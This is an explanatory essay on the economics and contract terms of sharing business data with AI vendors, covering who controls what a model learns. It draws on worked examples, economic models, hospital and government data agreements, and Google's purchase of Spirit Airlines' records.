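| Vendor's earnings | 45 | 48 | 63 |
| Vendor's payment at exit | 28.5 | 0 | Depends on the price |
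| Pump maker's result | 10.5 | −12 | Depends on the price |
| Vendor's result | 16.5 | 38 | Depends on the price |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 35 |

The two companies together do slightly better when the pump maker has control, but either arrangement wastes at least 8. Economists call this under-investment, and it happens because each company reasonably refuses to spend money when the other would get too much of the return.

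A pump maker that expects to lose 12 would ask for at least 12 before giving the vendor control. Its whole fee for three years is only 3, so a discount wouldn't be enough and the vendor would have to pay the pump maker. But a payment at signing changes only how the two divide the 26, because the pump maker keeps the money whether or not it labels data.

### When other numbers reverse the ranking

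Small changes to the example can change who should have control.

| Change to the example | Total if the pump maker controls | Total if the vendor controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 26 |
| Engineering adds 19.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| Engineering adds 21 | 38 | 29 |
| Labelling adds 11 | 18 | 26 |

If engineering adds 19.5 instead of 18, half of that is still less than 10, so the vendor builds only if it has control. Its work is now valuable enough that giving it control is the better arrangement. But if engineering adds 21, half is 10.5 and the vendor builds either way. It is then better to give control to the pump maker, which labels only if it has control. The parties therefore need to know whose work depends on having control as well as whose work is worth more.

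If labelling adds only 11, the pump maker's half is 5.5, so it doesn't label even when it has control. The vendor doesn't build either, and the total falls to 18.

The example also leaves out a benefit that could decide who should control the shared model. Labels improve the pump maker's own adapter too. If better forecasts for its own pumps cover the labeling cost of 6 during the contract, the pump maker will label the data no matter who controls the shared model later. The vendor should then keep control, because with control it will build too, which brings the total to 35. This is probably true of many ordinary contracts, in which clients correct a system's mistakes because they use it every day.

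### A price agreed in advance

The parties can do better than either row of the table by fixing a price when they sign. Suppose the contract lets the vendor pay 25 to keep the learning at exit. The vendor gets the full benefit of its engineering, since the price doesn't rise when it builds something better. But the pump maker gets 25 whether or not it labels, so it doesn't, and the total is 26 again.

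The price therefore has to depend on the labels. Suppose the vendor pays 21 for the learning, plus 8 if the labels pass an outside engineer's review of a random sample. Labelling costs the pump maker 6 and brings in 8, so it does the work. The vendor earns 63, spends 10 on engineering and pays the pump maker 29, which leaves it 24. The pump maker receives 29, loses 12 to its rivals and spends 6 on labelling, which leaves it 11. Both do better than they would by bargaining at exit, and their combined gain is 35.

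The contract needs to check only the labels, not the quality of the vendor's engineering, because the vendor bears the loss from its own bad work. So whether the vendor keeps the learning or the client keeps control, that party needs a way to reward the other's contribution.

A royalty can lead both firms to invest without any check. If the pump maker gets a share *s* of the earnings from its records, it labels them when 15*s* is more than 6, so *s* must be above 40 per cent. The vendor builds when 18(1 − *s*) is more than 10, so *s* must be below about 44 per cent. Both invest at 42 per cent, but with an equal split the vendor would not build.

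But the range is narrow, and with different numbers there may be no such share. Calculating the royalty also requires measuring what one client's records earned, and the vendor might have to retrain without them to find out. The vendor can't avoid this measurement by offering a share of all its revenue, because it has 40 clients and can't promise each 42 per cent.

### The last year of a contract

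Under-investment tends to get worse as the contract runs out. Suppose that labelling a year's failures costs the pump maker $20,000 and makes its own forecasts worth $15,000 more in each year that it can still use the adapter. Under a three-year contract, labelling done in the first year returns $45,000 in total, and labelling done in the second year returns $30,000. Labelling done in the last year returns only $15,000, less than it costs, so the pump maker stops.

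The vendor may stop even earlier. If improving the pump maker's adapter costs $30,000 and lets the vendor charge $12,000 a year more, the work pays for itself only if it is done in the first year. The vendor would keep improving the adapter for longer if it expected a renewal or could use what it learned for other clients.

An exit right for one side can therefore discourage the other. If the pump maker can leave with its labels and a working adapter, it will keep labelling until the contract ends. But if it can take the adapter without paying for the vendor's late improvements, the vendor has another reason not to make them. The parties can deal with this by letting the pump maker export its own labels freely and buy the improved adapter at a price they set at the start.

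### When nobody knows who has control

Many contracts don't specify who controls what a model learned from a client's data, and the law often doesn't either. In *The economics of ownership, access and trade in digital data*, a 2017 working paper for the European Commission's research centre, Duch-Brown, Martens and Mueller-Langer found that legal ownership of data was poorly defined and that whoever held the data usually decided what happened to it. They warned that this leaves data underused.

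For a trained model, the party in that position after exit is the vendor, because the weights are on its servers and the pump maker may never find out what it does with them. If the pump maker expects the vendor to keep the learning with probability *p*, and otherwise to have to bargain for it, labelling is worth 7.5 × (1 − *p*) to the pump maker. That is more than 6 only if *p* is below 20 per cent, so the pump maker will label only if it is more than 80 per cent sure of its control.

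Greater doubt may stop the pump maker from sharing at all. If the vendor builds and the two have to bargain, the pump maker gains 18, half of 30 + 18 − 12. If the vendor keeps the learning without bargaining, the pump maker loses 12. On average it loses whenever *p*, the probability of the second outcome, is above 60 per cent. At 80 per cent the expected loss is 6, or $600,000, and the pump maker would do better to keep its records out of the shared model and order only an adapter. The two companies then give up a joint gain of at least 26.

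The vendor could offer $600,000 at signing, since it expects to earn far more. But it would be paying for records it hasn't seen. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox: a buyer can't judge data without examining it, which lets it copy the data. They add that inspection won't reveal whether the seller had the right to share the data. A cautious vendor therefore offers little, and the clients with the best records have the most reason to refuse.

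Pump makers can share records of routine failures and withhold those of an unusual seal, which are worth the most to rivals. The vendor may never know that the withheld records exist. Some manufacturers might build their own forecasting systems instead. Darapaneni and colleagues use the economist Oliver Williamson's work to explain why companies keep data in internal silos. When an exchange is frequent, uncertain and useful mainly within one relationship, it can be cheaper to keep the work in-house than to trade. Telling companies to share more won't help unless those costs change.

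### When the user should own the data

*The Ownership of Data* (Dosis and Sand-Zantman, 2023) presents a formal model of a similar choice. A single firm sells a service to many individual users, whose use of it generates data. The firm can make money from the data, but users dislike losing privacy. Neither side can commit in advance to what it will do with the data, so the outcome depends on who owns the rights.

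If the firm owns the rights to its users' data, it exploits all the data. Heavy users foresee this and use the service less. If the users own the rights, they sell only as much data as they want to, but the firm no longer processes it. Dosis and Sand-Zantman prove that in their model, no contract signed beforehand can make the firm do so. Unprocessed data is worth less, so users don't earn much from it.

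In their model, users should own the rights when data is worth little, and the firm should own them when it is worth a lot. Each unit of data is worth *α* after processing, which costs *k*, and a fraction *δ* of that without processing. Users dislike having their data exploited, and *γ* is the strength of that dislike. Suppose *k* is 0.3, *δ* is 0.4 and *γ* is 0.6. Processing is worthwhile only if *α* is at least *k*/(1 − *δ*) = 0.5, so below that the users should own the rights, since the firm would add nothing. Above *k* + *γ* = 0.9, it is best to exploit all the data despite users' dislike, and the firm should own the rights. Between 0.5 and 0.9, the better owner changes from the users to the firm at some value of *α*, which may depend on whether the goal is the firm's profits or the users' welfare.

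The result depends on the same problem as the worked example, where the vendor doesn't build if the pump maker has control. But users in this model contribute only by using the service and don't label anything, so giving them control never produces the kind of effort that made control by the pump maker worth 27, compared with 26 for control by the vendor. The model probably favours vendors too much when clients have expertise to add.

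Dosis and Sand-Zantman's model fits the pump maker badly in other ways. A firm with lawyers can negotiate its own terms and can sometimes audit whether the vendor kept its promises. The pump maker worries mainly about its rivals, which the model leaves out. In the model, privacy costs rise with the amount of a user's own data, but the pump maker could lose more from 50 records of an unusual seal than from 5,000 ordinary ones. Jones and Tonetti also point out that Dosis and Sand-Zantman don't consider non-rivalry. The pump maker can keep its log, and even license it to another vendor, while the first vendor keeps its weights, so the choice between two owners is less stark than the model suggests.

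In an extension that is easier to apply, Dosis and Sand-Zantman let the firm sell two versions of its service, one that lets it exploit the data and one that doesn't. Both the firm and its users are better off than when the firm owns the data and offers only one version. Offering both versions is also better than user ownership if the data is valuable enough. Vendors that charge more for a private copy are doing something similar.

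### When competitors share with each other

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) focuses on rivalry between firms. Its main example is a city with a few taxi companies, each of which uses its trip data to schedule drivers. Pooling the data would cut each company's costs, but also its competitors' costs.

They assume that a company with *n* records has costs of *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*, so that more data helps but by less and less. A lower *β* means a harder learning task. The similarity of the companies' products is *γ*, which is close to 1 for near-identical products and 0 for unrelated ones. (This *γ* has nothing to do with the privacy cost above.) With two companies that each choose how much to produce, and *β* = 1, the first company gains from sharing if

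(2 − *γ*) × (1/*n*₁ − 1/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) > *γ* × (1/*n*₂ − 1/*n*₁).

The left side measures what the first company saves through its own better model, and the right side measures the lead it gives up over its rival.

Suppose one pump maker has 90,000 records and another has 30,000. If their pumps are very similar (*γ* = 0.8), the left side is 0.003 and the right side is 0.018, with records counted in thousands, so the larger company refuses. If they sell to different industries and *γ* is 0.2, the left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0044, so the larger company agrees by a small margin. The smaller company would agree in both cases.

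More generally, Tsoy and Konstantinov show that a company shares only with a partner that has enough data. Under their formula, when the pumps are similar (*γ* = 0.8) and *β* = 1, the partner must bring at least 39 per cent of the combined records. When the pumps are less similar (*γ* = 0.2), 24 per cent is enough. Companies are more willing to share when the learning task is harder (a lower *β*), but this matters less for similar pumps, where lowering *β* to 0.5 only reduces the threshold from 39 to 37 per cent. Companies that compete on price share less readily than those that choose how much to produce. In simulations with three or four companies, the groups that shared data also shrank as products became more alike.

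If the companies can share part of their data and bargain over how much, the smaller one still shares all of it. In the example with similar pumps, the larger one would share about 5 per cent of its records, or roughly 4,100. A vendor's standard clause usually covers whatever the client submits, so a large manufacturer that wants this result has to choose which records to send.

In Tsoy and Konstantinov's analysis, both companies keep using the better model, which is the biggest difference from a vendor contract. A pump maker that leaves its vendor loses access to the model. Its own costs stay where they were while its rivals' costs fall, so under the same formulas it loses whenever *γ* is above zero. Sharing that looks attractive during the contract can therefore leave the pump maker worse off overall, unless it is paid for the years after it leaves. Tsoy and Konstantinov also assume that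 all the companies' data is of the same kind, that training costs nothing and that there are no legal obstacles. The first assumption excludes a company with secret knowledge about an unusual seal, and the main results don't include a vendor that charges a fee.

Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study companies that compete on the quality of their predictions. A company with a better model attracts more buyers and closes more of the sales. They propose a way of sharing data that leaves relative market shares unchanged and raises every company's profit by the same percentage.

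Suppose a model trained on *x* thousand records gives a good answer *x*/(*x* + 1) of the time, and buyers choose between two companies in proportion to how often each company's model gives a good answer. Company A has 3,000 records and Company B has 1,000.

| | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's share of buyers | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 0.45 | 0.20 |
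| Equal-gain sharing | 80% | 53.3% | 60% | 0.48 | 0.213 |
| One model for both | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under equal-gain sharing, A gets all of B's records, B gets only about 143 of A's, and both earn 6.7 per cent more. If the two pool everything and use the same model, their total profit is higher, but A's falls by 11 per cent while B's doubles. A vendor that sells one shared model to 40 manufacturers is offering them full pooling, the last row of the table. The manufacturers that the vendor needs most, those with the most data, have the strongest reason to stay out.

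Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested their scheme on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies, which trained models to predict the type of hotel a traveller would book. Profits rose by 8 to 68 per cent. The gains were largest when predictions were hard and the companies started with similar amounts of data. A single company could gain at most 0.04 per cent by hiding some of its records, and two acting together could gain at most 1.4 per cent.

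These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated companies whose data was divided at random, so no company had a kind of booking that the others lacked. A trusted party also handed out the raw records, and real manufacturers would probably not want their rivals to hold their logs, even 143 entries at a time. A vendor could try to imitate the scheme by giving better forecasts to clients that contribute more, but it would need several versions of its model or a design with removable parts, such as FlexOlmo. Colin-Mourre and colleagues also don't consider what happens when a company leaves. Under their scheme, it would at least keep the records it had received, whereas a client that leaves a shared model normally keeps nothing.

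### When the vendor is the competitor

Sometimes the vendor competes with its client, for instance if the pump maker sells a troubleshooting service and the vendor starts to answer the same questions. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) found that the client might then be willing to pay the vendor to take its data.

In one economic model, a content company decides what fraction of its data to share with an AI platform. The platform can then buy more from outside experts. Users go to the platform if it has the answer they want, and otherwise to the company. In one example, a full set of expert data costs the platform 0.32, and all the users together are worth 1 to whichever side gets them. If the company shares nothing, the platform buys a full set from experts and gets all the users, so it earns 0.68 and the company earns 0.

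Now suppose that the company shares 68 per cent of its data and pays the platform 0.1 per unit to take it. Buying the remaining 32 per cent would cost the platform 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.102 and bring it extra users worth the same amount, so it doesn't buy. The company keeps 32 per cent of the users and pays 0.068, which leaves it 0.252. The platform gets 0.748. Both are better off than if the company had refused to share.

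Refusing to share protects the pump maker only if the vendor can't get similar records elsewhere, and this vendor has 39 other manufacturers to ask. Where substitutes are easy to find, the pump maker's control over its records is worth less than it may think. That control is worth much more for records of the unusual seal. In the model, if expert data costs the platform more than the users are worth, the threat disappears, and the company no longer has a reason to pay.

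Clients are unlikely to start paying vendors, however. The result depends on a limit on the platform's total data, so every record it takes from the company leaves less room for expert data. Taitler and colleagues justify the limit by the cost of storing and processing data, but a vendor of pump forecasts is unlikely to reach such a limit. The platform must also accept everything the company offers, at a price that neither of them sets. When the two sources of data overlap less, both sides can benefit from the platform paying the company.

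### Who could hold the residual rights

Someone other than the pump maker or the vendor could also hold the right to decide about unforeseen uses. Darapaneni and colleagues describe three possible holders and a typical risk for each.

| Who decides | Typical risk | In the shared model |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that controls the data | It exploits uses that nobody foresaw | The vendor sells the insurance product without asking |
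| The person whom the data describes | Requests for consent wear people out, and they refuse by default | The vendor has to ask 40 manufacturers about every new use |
| A regulated intermediary | It serves its own interests or those of a powerful party | A body set up by the manufacturers favours its largest members |

The first two columns come from their book, which deals mostly with individuals and Indian privacy law. A manufacturer is less likely than a phone user to click "agree" without reading, but it may ignore a request or leave it with its legal department for six months. The vendor also needs consent from many clients. If 40 clients each independently have a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is only 13 per cent. Duch-Brown and colleagues call this an anti-commons problem, in which so many parties can block a use that valuable data goes unused. The vendor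 could leave out the clients that refuse, but only if it had kept their contributions separate.

The starting position also affects what people agree to. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an experiment that gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that tracked their purchases, then offered to swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1 per cent kept it, while only 9.7 per cent of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to switch. Companies may be less sensitive to this than shoppers, but a vendor whose standard contract already allows training will probably get more data than one that has to ask for permission.

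An intermediary could reduce the number of negotiations by deciding for all 40 clients under rules they had approved. India has a similar system for financial records, in which licensed "account aggregators" pass on data they may not see or sell. The firm that receives the data pays them for each request. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an intermediary paid by one side will tend to serve that side unless somebody enforces its duties. If the vendor pays the intermediary, the manufacturers should at least choose who runs it.

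Such a body could also check the labels in the worked example, where the price of 21 plus 8 for good labels works only if both companies trust the checker. An intermediary with its own engineers could do this for every client, and could let a vendor inspect a sample of a new client's records without giving the vendor a copy.

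## Contracts for sensitive data

The figures in the pump maker's bargain were invented, because companies seldom publish the contracts under which they share sensitive records. But a patient's lawsuit exposed the University of Chicago's agreement with Google, and Spirit Airlines had to file the sale of its data with a bankruptcy court. The US government also publishes the rules its agencies follow when they buy AI.

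### Hospital records

In December 2016 the University of Chicago Medical Center agreed to give Google the records of patients it had treated between 2010 and June 2016. Google used them to train models that predict patients' future health needs. The hospital removed direct identifiers but kept the dates, and Google promised not to identify anyone, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). In return, the university received a perpetual licence to use the trained models and their predictions for its own non-commercial research.

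Google granted the licence, so it evidently kept the models. The university had a permanent right to use what the models had learned, but only for research. Read literally, that term would not let a doctor use a prediction to decide when to send a patient home. A pump maker with the same term could study its adapter indefinitely, but would need further permission to use the adapter to schedule repairs.

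The licence also carried a legal risk. HIPAA generally forbids a hospital to disclose identifiable patient information in return for payment unless the patients authorise it, and payment includes benefits in kind. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, argued that the licence was such a payment. A hospital avoids the problem if its records count as de-identified, which is harder to achieve when they include treatment dates.

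Dinerstein also argued that Google could identify him by matching the dates with location data from its apps, that he had overpaid for care that was supposed to be confidential, and that he deserved part of what the university had gained. A trial judge dismissed his case in 2020. In July 2023 the appeals court upheld the dismissal because Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the concrete injury a federal court requires. The court found the risk that Google might identify him too speculative. It also held that a broken promise was not enough by itself, and neither was the university's gain, since Dinerstein had lost no money.

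The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the exchange was lawful. In practice, its ruling leaves the hospital as almost the only party that can enforce Google's promise in federal court. The same requirement applies to companies, so a pump maker that sues in federal court over a broken training ban should claim a loss of its own, such as a lost sale, as well as pointing to the vendor's profit.

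Some British hospitals have negotiated other forms of compensation. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, about a million anonymised eye scans to train a system that recognises eye disease. Under terms that DeepMind announced in 2018, Moorfields' doctors could use the system free for five years at all 30 of its sites if it passed clinical trials. Moorfields also kept the dataset that DeepMind had cleaned and labelled, and its researchers were already using it in other studies. The dataset may be more valuable to Moorfields than free use of the system, because the hospital can train a different model on it after the five years are over.

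In agreements announced to the stock market, several National Health Service trusts let Sensyne Health, a British company, analyse anonymised patient records in return for shares in the company and a royalty on what it earned. The shares lost most of their value in 2022, when Sensyne nearly ran out of cash. The value of this form of payment depends on the vendor's survival.

### Government records

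The US government's rule on training is less open to dispute than most commercial contracts. In April 2025 the director of the White House budget office required federal agencies to make sure that their contracts for AI systems "permanently prohibit" vendors from using non-public agency data to further train "publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" without the agency's explicit consent (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). The ban also covers the AI system's outputs.

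The word "permanently" makes clear that the training ban survives the end of the contract. Because the ban covers outputs, it also rules out distilling an agency's adapter into a shared model. An adapter that only the agency uses is still allowed, since nobody else can buy it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that a vendor trains on one agency's records and sells only to other agencies, because that model might not count as "commercially available".

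Vought also told agencies to plan for the end of a contract. They should negotiate licences that don't lock them in to one vendor, and make sure that whatever they need to run and monitor a system stays available for as long as they need it. Vendors should keep agency data only when reasonably necessary for the contract. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* interprets the section on intellectual property as ensuring that agencies can keep using any model trained on their data. It also notes that the training ban wasn't in the Biden administration's version.

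If the pump maker had these terms, its vendor could not train the shared model on the pump maker's records, and the pump maker could keep using its adapter after the contract ended. But it would still depend on the owner of the base model.

The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025, and to older ones that they renew after that date. They don't apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, so some of the government's most sensitive data falls outside the ban. They also don't cover common products with some AI built in, such as word processors, or AI that a contractor chooses to use on its own initiative. A consultant who pastes an agency's draft budget into a chatbot could therefore allow it to be used for training, unless the consulting contract forbids this. Vought advises agencies to consider making contractors disclose their use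 of AI.

The memo instructs agencies, and a vendor is bound only by its own contract. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* argues that the government will have to change its main purchasing regulation before directives like these bind contractors. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, proposed an AI contract clause that would restrict training on government data.

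### What Spirit Airlines sold

Spirit Airlines stopped flying in May 2026, during its second bankruptcy. In August, Google won an auction for the airline's internal records with a $10 million bid and said it would use them to improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November.

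PPC Land's *Google wins bankrupt Spirit Airlines data for 10 million* (2026) describes the assets listed in the August draft. They included 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams records, 667,563 requests to the IT department, and 516 collections of source code with about 30 million lines. Google would also get fares, maintenance tasks, board presentations, litigation files and the negotiating history of Spirit's contracts with other companies. Spirit held back 97.5 million passenger profiles and about 31 million call recordings. It reserved the right to sell its passenger list, with each traveller's yearly spending, to hotel and travel companies.

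Records like these show how people in a large company work. For example, an engineer reports a fault by email, someone opens a ticket, a programmer changes the code and a manager asks about the delay. Experts cited in Smalley's (2026) *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* expect the data to help train AI agents for professional work. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests that Google could use it for tools that combine several systems to work out how a team handled a task.

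The records are useful for this only if the links between them survive the removal of names. The August draft required the firm that removed identities to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that the same person or object keeps the same label everywhere. If the firm replaces a pilot's name with "Employee 4127" in every email, ticket and crew schedule, Google can follow that pilot's work from one system to another. But if one of Employee 4127's emails complains about a diversion on a particular night, anyone who knows who flew that plane also knows who wrote all of Employee 4127's other messages.

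Google had a lot of influence over the firm that would anonymise the data. Constantin (2026), in *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*, notes that the firm had to be "acceptable to or designated by Buyer". Google would pay the firm on top of the $10 million, and could review and comment on the process. Constantin considers this standard commercial drafting, though not what people would expect of an independent audit. Google had a reason to want as much detail as possible left in the data, and the seller, which was closing down, had little reason to object.

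### The objections and the revised terms

The flight attendants' union objected in a court filing, arguing that the sale's protections were designed for passengers while the contents were "disproportionately employee-facing" (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The August draft included payroll, tax, training and recruiting records, with employee files going back to 1986. Google replied that it would receive no personal information. The union asked the court only to keep out anything that could be traced to individuals, not to stop the sale.

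In a letter dated 8 October and published by Rep. Hoyle's office (2026), members of Congress asked Google and Spirit for six safeguards. They wanted workers to have a say in how the firm removed identities, and they wanted the flight attendants' emails and chats left out. They also asked for enforceable limits on how Google or anyone else could later use, keep or pass on the employee data, and for a ban on drawing conclusions about identifiable groups of workers. Smalley counted 121 federal lawmakers among the deal's critics.

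The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, raised a different objection. In competition cases in the United States and Europe, Google has resisted orders to share its search data with rivals, in effect arguing that nobody can truly anonymise it. Chapell found it odd that Google was now relying on anonymisation to buy an airline's emails. Search queries may well be harder to anonymise than maintenance tickets, but emails are more like search queries than like tickets.

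Google accepted stricter terms in November, and the union dropped its objection provided that the court's order matched them. Vasile (2026) reported in *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* that Google would still get most of the corporate information it had wanted, including millions of emails and chats.

| | August draft | November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff records | Payroll, tax, training and recruiting records included | Medical, payroll, disciplinary and grievance records excluded |
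| Removing identities | A firm that Google chose or accepted, at Google's expense | An outside contractor, held to a higher standard |
| Checking the work | The firm certified its work to Google's reasonable satisfaction | An independent assessor, chosen with the union, reviews the risk before the contractor can certify |
| Identifying people | Google promised not to do so intentionally | Google may not do so or attempt it |
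| Passing the data on | Allowed if the recipient made the same promise | Google must keep the data confidential |

The independent assessor is probably the most useful change, because the first draft gave nobody outside the deal a say in whether the data was safe to hand over. But Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever a company copies, licenses or loses a dataset like this, someone eventually finds a way to connect the records.

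All these safeguards protect people, but the reported terms don't limit what Google's models may learn from Spirit's pricing, scheduling or repairs, who may use those models, or how long Google may keep them. As far as the reports show, the lawmakers also didn't get their ban on drawing conclusions about groups of workers. A model could learn how flight attendants typically respond to a last-minute schedule change without identifying any of them.

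### A sale compared with a licence

Because Spirit sold its data outright, Google never has to return or delete it, and nobody will have to argue about whether running a trained model still counts as using the data. A licensor has more control. When Fastcase decided that Alexi had gone beyond the research purposes in its licence, it could terminate the licence and sue, as Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) recounts. Spirit's creditors can't do that, and they will get no more than the $10 million from the sale even if Google's models turn out to be worth far more than anybody expected.

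They also can't sell the same records again, although a licensor could. Several companies can use the same data at once, so Spirit could in principle have licensed it to more than one AI company, but the August draft barred it from selling the assets to anyone else. PPC Land quotes a commenter on X who thought the records were worth three to five times what Google paid and suggested that a reseller could have sold them to several laboratories. Mercor, which supplies training data, had bid $7.5 million in the auction. Afterwards Micro1, another supplier, tried to outbid Google, according to SiliconANGLE. So with more time, Spirit might have received more than Google's $10 million.

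PPC Land compares the price with Google's licence for Reddit posts, reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Even if the whole price was for Spirit's roughly 600 million emails and chats, and none of it for the software and flight records, Google paid less than two cents per message. The two deals aren't closely comparable, because Reddit's users write new posts every day, which gives Google a reason to keep paying, whereas Spirit's archive will never grow.

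The Spirit price is an even worse guide to what a working company should ask. In the worked example, the pump maker lost $1.2 million because the shared model made its rivals' pumps more reliable. Spirit has no flights left to fill, so it loses nothing if a competitor learns from its pricing. But most of the companies whose contracts and correspondence were in its files are still in business, and the sale could hurt them. Removing individuals' names doesn't hide the discount that a parts supplier gave Spirit. The union complained in its filing that the sale documents didn't address whether the records were confidential.

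Google took on some of that risk. Under the August draft, it bought the data "as is" and gave up any complaint that the data infringed someone else's rights. Spirit guaranteed only that it owned the assets and could sell them, and those guarantees ended when the sale closed. If a supplier shows that Google received its trade secrets, Google may have nobody to sue. The supplier's claim against Google would depend on what Google knew or should have known.

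If the pump maker's vendor went bankrupt, its most valuable asset might be the records of 40 manufacturers, and a buyer would probably want them together with the shared model. The pump maker's contract should therefore state that its records remain its own property and that the vendor may not transfer them. American bankruptcy law lets licensees of certain intellectual property, including trade secrets, keep their rights when the licensor goes bankrupt. This might help a pump maker with a licence to its adapter, but the law doesn't require the bankrupt vendor to keep running the servers.

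### Companies that hold back

Some companies respond to uncertainty by limiting what they send to AI vendors, as the theory of withholding predicts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which summarises a September 2026 report by the news site The Information, names the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir among the firms that restrict their use of advanced models. Some companies have limited which models their employees may use and for which tasks, and some have asked vendors for assurances about their data. Zero-retention agreements, under which the vendor stores nothing, and servers with no outside connection have become important to some large users.

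According to the report, the companies fear that vendors will train models on their intellectual property. But the report traces the problem to a change Anthropic made in June, which lets it keep business clients' data from its Fable model to detect misuse. Keeping data isn't training on it, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business terms still rule out training by default. Both vendors say they use the metadata they collect to understand how clients use their services.

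So at least some of these companies seem to be guarding against something their contracts already forbid. The report doesn't establish why. They may not trust the promise, since a client can't see what a vendor does with stored prompts. They may be worried about hackers or court orders, which can expose stored data even if the vendor never trains on it. Nvidia and Palantir also sell AI products, so they may not want a possible competitor to see how their engineers work. If distrust is the main reason, a clearer clause on who owns what a model learns would lead clients to share little more data unless they could also check that the vendor obeyed it.

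Nobody seems to have measured how much more data companies would share if their contracts settled who controls what a model learns from it. Public contracts don't show this, because they come only from parties that agreed to share. Some of them are also heavily redacted. When the National Health Service in England published its 2023 contract with Palantir for a national data platform, it blacked out most of the pages.

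A researcher could use Anthropic's June change as a test, comparing how much confidential work companies gave the model before and after it, and whether those with zero-retention agreements behaved differently. That would measure the effect of retention rather than of rights in the weights. To measure the effect of those rights, the researcher would need a vendor that offered some clients control of what its models learned from them and offered similar clients its ordinary terms. The vendor would also have to count the records each group handed over, since only vendors have those numbers.
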